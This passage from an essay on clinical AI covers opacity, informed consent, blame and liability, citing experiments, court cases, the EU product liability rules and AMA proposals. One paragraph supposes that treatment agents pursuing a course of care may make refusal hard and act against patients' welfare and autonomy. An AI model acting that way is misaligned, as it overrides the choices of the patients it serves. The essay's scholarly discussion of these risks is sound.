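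The main problem here is the software's goal, not its opacity. Even if Watson's makers had explained every step of the calculation, the list would still have ranked treatments by survival. A black box that predicted survival and side effects separately would have served the patient better, because she could have weighed them herself. She needs to know what the software is designed to achieve, and its makers can always tell her that because they chose the goal.

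### What a patient must understand to consent

Doctors in many countries need a patient's free and informed consent before they treat her. Lang and colleagues take from Ryan Felder the argument that the explanatory gap may undermine that consent. Felder's *Coming to Terms with the Black Box Problem* (2021) also argues that good test results are not enough to justify using a system in medicine, because patients' trust in doctors depends on somebody being accountable. Felder concludes that hospitals should not use systems that create serious gaps in accountability.

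One reply to the argument from consent is that patients seldom understand how their treatment works. Few people would call a patient's consent to lithium invalid just because nobody can fully explain how the drug works. She needs to know her options, what each might do to her and how likely that is. A doctor can tell her this about an opaque AI system if the hospital has tested it properly.

Critics answer that the doctor who prescribes lithium knows more than this comparison suggests. She knows what kinds of patients took part in the trials and which facts about this patient make the drug suitable. If a black box recommends a treatment, she may not know which facts mattered. The critics think this compromises care as well as consent. A patient who doubts an upsetting diagnosis may refuse treatment unless someone can explain the diagnosis, and one with bad side effects may stop treatment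 unless he knows why it is worth continuing. Respecting patients also means answering their questions. These critics would allow doctors to use a black box when they can confirm its recommendation themselves, or when a patient is so ill that he has little to lose.

This is a good argument against a doctor who passes on a treatment recommendation and can say nothing more about it, but it is less persuasive as a general rule. Clinical trials can give her reasons for a treatment wherever the idea came from, and the hospital can test which facts about the patient changed the recommendation. For diagnosis, the rule would also deprive patients of the system's help when it detects something that doctors cannot confirm. Some patients would accept that loss in return for an explanation and others would not, so respect for their autonomy seems to favour asking them.

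AI can also give patients more choice. *High-reward, high-risk technologies?* (Corfmat, Martineau and Régis, 2025) warns that black boxes can erode autonomy, but also says that wider access to AI can increase it. A patient who has used a language model to prepare for an appointment may ask about a treatment her doctor would not have mentioned. Ranisch and Salloch describe agents that ask patients about their preferences or obtain their consent to the next step in their care. That could help people who find it hard to speak frankly to a doctor. But an agent whose goal is to complete a course of treatment has little incentive to make refusing easy, and Ranisch and Salloch warn that such systems may act against patients' welfare and autonomy.

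The deferential radiologist suspected cancer, but he accepted the system's contrary judgement without telling the patient about the disagreement. The patient therefore lost a choice that the radiologist could have offered without knowing how the system worked. Assuming, as before, that half of such tumours are malignant, he could have said that the system was usually right in these disagreements, but that there was still about a 23% chance of cancer and a biopsy would probably settle the question. The patient might have wanted the biopsy.

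If the patient had heard all this and refused, the patient would have been partly responsible for the delay. Because nobody asked, the people who chose for the patient are responsible for all of it. The radiologist may not deserve blame for trusting the system, but he is harder to excuse for keeping the disagreement to himself.

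## Who is blamed and who is liable when clinical AI causes harm

People who believe in a responsibility gap think that nobody deserves blame for some harms, but somebody may still be blamed for them. The patient's family may blame the deferential radiologist whether or not he deserves it, and a court may order a company to pay them although nobody there did anything wrong. The evidence so far gives more reason to fear that the wrong person will be blamed than that nobody will be.

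### Whom people blame

In 2016 John Danaher warned of a "retribution gap", which arises when people want to punish someone for a serious harm caused by a machine but nobody deserves punishment. People may then pick a scapegoat, and companies might encourage them to blame the machine. If courts keep refusing to punish anyone, people may lose trust in the law. Danaher later argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome.

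Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested part of this with a version of Sparrow's story about surrendering soldiers. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or were not native speakers. In the story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the others that it was EMEX2, an AI system able to make its own decisions. All participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were for it.

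People judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions, but they divided the responsibility differently. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations.

| Difference in moral responsibility | US | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much less people held the AI pilot responsible than the human pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| How much more they held the general responsible when the pilot was an AI | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

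If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.7 means that about 69% of the time, a randomly chosen reader of the AI version would rate the general as more responsible than a randomly chosen reader of the human version would.

On average, people were willing to hold a machine morally responsible, though Sparrow had expected them not to be. They rated EMEX2's responsibility above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to it in Japan. The average rating for the pilot and general together was about the same in both versions, so people who read about the AI seem to have shifted some responsibility from the pilot to the general.

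Kneer and Christen conclude that Danaher was right about people's desire for someone to blame, but the experiment supports a weaker claim because they did not ask participants whether they wanted to punish anyone. The participants also judged a deliberate war crime, which is very different from a misread X-ray. And they could not rate the people who built EMEX2, so we cannot tell whether they would have blamed the general less if they could have blamed the makers.

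Kneer and Christen also write that people partly excuse commanders who work with machines, but participants in their own study judged the general more harshly when he worked with a machine than with a human pilot. They still held him less responsible than the human pilot. By contrast, in an experiment by Feier and colleagues that Kneer and Christen cite, superiors escaped more punishment by delegating to machines than to people. Kneer and Christen accept that such judgements depend heavily on context.

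Two experiments tested how mock jurors judge doctors who use AI. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after an AI system recommended a treatment. When the system had recommended the standard treatment, people were more lenient if the doctor had accepted the advice than if she had rejected it. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues described a patient suing a radiologist for missing an abnormality. People were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the system had missed it too. They tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist when told how often the system raised false alarms.

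Jurors like these would probably be fairly lenient toward the deferential radiologist, since he and the system gave the same answer. They would be harder on a colleague who overruled the system and turned out to be wrong. A doctor who knows this has a reason to defer even when her own judgement is better, so she is less likely to use her final say to protect the patient.

### The nearest human

M. C. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the human closest to it, even if that person barely controlled it, while the technology and the organisation behind it keep their reputation. Smith and colleagues apply Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to doctors.

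One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the control room indicator showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators trusted the indicator and made the accident worse, and they received much of the blame. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot had disconnected about four and a half minutes before the crash. News coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish points out that years of automation had left pilots with little practice at the kind of flying they suddenly had to do.

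Elish picked these cases because she thought people had misplaced the blame, so the cases cannot show how often this happens. The operators and pilots also made real mistakes, but someone can deserve some blame and still get far more than their share. For example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the driver who was supposed to be supervising it had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's approach to safety. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

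A company can use a contract to create a crumple zone before any harm occurs. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes a lawsuit in Alabama over a death that followed the use of software to screen for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Giving doctors the final say is supposed to let them control the software, but it can also protect the people who sell it.

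Doctors seem to expect to be held responsible when clinical AI causes harm. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* surveyed 51 patients in Liège, Belgium, then interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians. The physicians accepted responsibility for tools they did not control, but one radiologist said it would be better if developers took it, because software that doctors still have to supervise and answer for is "not worth the money". Another complained that the software never indicates when it is uncertain. Radiologists also described pressure to adopt the software whether or not they found it useful.

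Patients wanted an identifiable doctor to answer for mistakes. "There has to be a physician behind it", one said. They were more willing to forgive a doctor's error than an AI's, and tended to say this was because a doctor can take responsibility and give reasons. Their wish is reasonable, but it also helps to keep the blame on doctors for failures they had little control over.

The interviews may overstate how much patients focus on doctors. The interviewers asked whether responsibility should lie with the doctor, the developer or both, and did not offer the hospital as an answer. Most of the patients had no known experience of diagnostic AI and were reacting to a description of a future tool. The interviews are better evidence of what physicians expect to happen to them after an error than of what would happen.

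### Paying without being at fault

Courts can order someone to pay without deciding who deserves blame. In most countries an injured patient has to prove negligence, which means showing that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor, and harmed her as a result. The standard is the same for everyone, so an exhausted or inexperienced doctor who did their best can be legally negligent without deserving much moral blame. The doctor's employer usually has to pay for that negligence even if it took every precaution.

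Whether the radiologist was negligent would depend on what other competent radiologists would have done. If most would have ordered a biopsy whenever they suspected cancer, he was probably negligent, however good the system's record. If deferring to the system had become normal practice, the family would probably lose their case.

Proving the cause can be just as hard. In *Gregg v Scott*, which Britain's highest court decided in 2005, a doctor negligently mistook a cancerous lump for a harmless one. The delay reduced the patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The patient got no compensation for the lost chance, because he would probably not have been cured even without the delay. Some American states allow compensation for such a loss.

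A patient can sue the maker under product liability law. In principle, she need only show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her. But American courts often judge a design by whether a safer one was feasible, or a warning by whether it was reasonable, and both tests are close to asking whether the maker took enough care. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product.

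Strict liability in its purest form requires neither carelessness nor a defect. Someone who uses explosives, for example, may have to pay for the damage they cause, no matter how carefully they worked.

The earlier example of a tool that makes 250 errors in 10,000 scans shows how much the choice of rule matters. If each error costs patients $20,000 on average, all 250 cost them $5 million. The maker could spend $600,000 retraining the software for images from old machines, which would prevent 50 errors and save patients $1 million.

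Under a negligence rule that worked perfectly, a court would find the maker careless if it did not pay to retrain the software, so the maker would retrain it. The 200 patients whom the software still harmed would bear the remaining $4 million in losses. Under strict liability, the maker would also retrain the software, because doing so would save it $1 million in claims, but it would then pay the remaining $4 million itself, or $400 per scan.

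Negligence rules are imperfect, especially for opaque software. If only one in five of the 50 patients could prove that the maker should have prevented the error, the maker would expect to pay them $200,000, so leaving the problem alone would be cheaper than fixing it. Königs argued that careless makers would still fear having to pay. But that fear depends on whether patients can prove carelessness, which strict liability does not require.

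But applying strict liability only to software could favour worse care. A doctor who is right 85% of the time makes 1,500 errors in 10,000 scans. At the same average cost per error, they would do $30 million of damage, but patients would bear most of it because most honest errors are not negligent. A hospital comparing prices would see an extra $400 per scan for the software and no such charge for the doctor, although the doctor's errors do an average of $3,000 of damage per scan. New Zealand avoids this problem by using public funds to compensate people for injuries from treatment, whoever or whatever made the mistake, but patients largely give up the right to sue for compensation. The fund then needs other ways to make hospitals and companies careful.

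### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It confirms that software is a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or over the internet. A patient has to show that the product was defective and caused her harm, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. When judging safety, courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after release.

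The drafters also tried to deal with opacity. If a patient has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must then presume that the product was defective, unless the company shows otherwise, in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
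- Technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove even with the evidence, and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

Similar presumptions apply to whether the defect caused the harm, so a patient can win without anyone explaining how the network reached its result.

These rules would give the family of the radiologist's patient only limited help, because the family would still have to show that a defect was at least likely. If the software was more accurate than radiologists, and its maker had truthfully said that it misses a few tumours in every hundred, one missed tumour would not show that it was less safe than people were entitled to expect. The family would have a much stronger claim if the maker had known that the software often misread images from old machines and had not disclosed this.

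A maker can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. It resembles the epistemic condition for moral responsibility but is much stricter, because the maker's own ignorance is not enough. The maker also remains liable for defects that its updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety, which gives it a reason to watch for a decline in accuracy.

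The directive is aimed at makers and sellers, and an injured patient who wants to sue a doctor or hospital still depends on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union*, written while both directives were still proposals, Solaiman and Malik (2024) argued that such rules come too late for patients because they apply only after someone has been harmed. They added that weak regulation beforehand could shift power from patients and doctors to private companies. This is a good reason not to rely on liability alone, though a company that expects to pay for harm has some incentive to prevent it.

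### American doctors ask for protection

*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports the view of Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, that health care providers in most US states are liable if something goes wrong while they are using an AI tool. He also described a standoff between hospitals and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them.

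The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's biggest group of physicians, published a framework for dividing liability on 29 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), each party's share depends on its authority, its access to information and its ability to prevent or reduce harm. This leads to three kinds of responsibility:

| Party | What it answers for |
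|---|---|
| Developers | What they design and build |
| Health systems | Where and how they put the AI to work |
| Physicians | The clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise |

Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarises the AMA's reasoning that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when so much of its development and use is outside their control. This reasoning turns Elish's complaint into a policy, and it resembles Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed what they can control.

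Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, adds that the framework targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. Under such a clause, a hospital might agree to cover any damages the vendor owes, so the hospital would pay even if a court found the vendor liable. Unless legislators or hospitals address these clauses, dividing liability carefully may have little effect on who pays.

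In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA thinks a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product should be responsible for the product's harmful errors. One of the AMA's examples is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor has no way of checking.

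Part of this is older AMA policy. Under principles reported by Nashville Medical News, anyone who mandates the use of AI must take on the liability, and developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for misdiagnoses.

The framework is easier to defend than the shield. A doctor can use a product as intended and still ignore an obvious warning, for example by giving more fluid to a patient who visibly has too much. A badly drafted law might protect her, but the October principle would not, because she could have exercised her own judgement. It also would not fully protect the deferential radiologist, who suspected cancer and could have recommended a biopsy or told the patient about the disagreement. But the hospital would have to answer for having no rule about disagreements, and the company for any weakness it should have found.

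The AMA represents doctors, and its proposals would, unsurprisingly, move costs to other groups, which have proposals of their own. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because flaws in black boxes are hard to identify. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid extra monitoring requirements that aren't based on a product's actual risk. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that the companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. If he is right, the Alabama decision may prove unusual, though contracts like the one in that case could still affect the result.

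### Insuring or licensing the machine

The AMA's framework is hardest to apply when no physician makes the decision. This is the case after the first stage of Doctronic's prescription pilot in Utah, so there is no doctor to blame. Anderson said at Newsweek's AI Health Summit that Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance and that Utah was considering shared liability. He thought this might be a sign that technology companies will accept part of the liability for systems that work with less supervision.

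Insurance makes it more likely that a patient who wins a claim will get paid, even if the company is small. It could also encourage safety, if the insurer checks the software and charges more when its record is bad. But the insurer has few past claims on which to base the price of covering a new kind of service. A malpractice policy normally pays when a professional was negligent, and it is not obvious what negligence means for software, which cannot be careful or careless. A court could compare the software's decision with what a competent doctor would have done, or ask whether the company tested it properly, and the two approaches could lead to different results for the same wrong renewal.

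Nonalgorithmic describes a more ambitious answer, a model bill that the Cicero Institute published in September 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. The institute is a policy group that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale set up. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions of the bill, but neither passed. The bill would let a state license a company as a health care provider that treats patients through AI, including AI that diagnoses and prescribes without a human supervising each case. Patients who relied on such a service would have a provider-patient relationship with it, much as they would with a doctor.

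A new company would get a two-year provisional licence, and a full one once its system performed at least as well as a "reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state did not decide on its application within 90 days, the company would automatically get the provisional licence on its own sworn statement. Companies would have to carry insurance. Each would name a physician as medical director, and that physician would not be professionally liable for the AI's outputs merely because of the position.

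The bill deals with Elish's problem better than most proposals in one respect, because it makes the company the provider instead of putting a doctor in front of it to absorb the blame. But it would also cap damages for non-economic harm, such as pain and grief, for companies in its "sandbox", a scheme for testing new services. The cap would affect children and retired people most, because they have few lost earnings to claim for. It would also give companies less reason to prevent errors, because they would not have to pay for all the harm those errors cause.

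Azra Bihorac, who publishes Nonalgorithmic, objects that a licensed doctor can be examined, disciplined and asked to explain a choice, whereas a company can only be fined or lose its licence. But a state could also require the company's managers to explain how they tested the software and why they released it. They may still be unable to explain why the software refused a particular patient's renewal.

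The AMA would also license AI, but under its 13 October framework for AI that takes on clinical functions, a licence authorises a system to do one defined task and does not make it a practitioner. In the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the answer is "not AI". A single-task licence fits better with London's advice to use a system only for the exact task it was tested on. Either kind of licence could leave a patient without a remedy unless the law also specifies who pays.

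### What payment leaves unsettled

A good liability rule can cover a patient's care and a family's lost income, and make it expensive to sell or use carelessly made software. None of this requires deciding whether anyone deserves blame, so even people who accept Matthias's argument can support such a rule.

If the retribution gap is real, though, an insurer's payment will not satisfy some families. A company that settles a claim usually admits nothing, and these families may mostly want a person who will answer to them. Kneer and Christen's participants held somebody responsible in both versions of their story. The patients in Liège talked more about responsibility and explanation than about punishment. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who get a full explanation still want to blame someone.

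Lawsuits can produce explanations, because courts can make companies hand over documents. But the parties often settle before that happens, and the documents may show only how the company tested its software. A family also has to know that software was involved before they can ask about it. Twelve of the 51 patients in the Liège survey were unsure whether AI had played a part in their own diagnosis, and the physicians disagreed about whether to tell patients. Some feared that mentioning it would cause confusion or needless anxiety. Solaiman and Malik cite analyses suggesting that American doctors will generally not be liable for failing to tell patients that they considered an AI recommendation. The AMA has called for disclosure and documentation when AI directly affects a patient's care, according to Imaging Technology News. Without such a record, developers may never have to pay for harm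 their software causes, even if the law makes them liable for it.

Legislators have done more to make apologies possible. Most American states stop patients from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence against her, though fewer protect an admission of fault. In England and Wales, an apology does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence. Such laws would reduce the radiologist's risk in apologising, as Lang and colleagues want him to, but they cannot make him say anything useful. Even if the hospital's insurer paid the family in full and he told them how sorry he was, they might never learn that he had suspected cancer.
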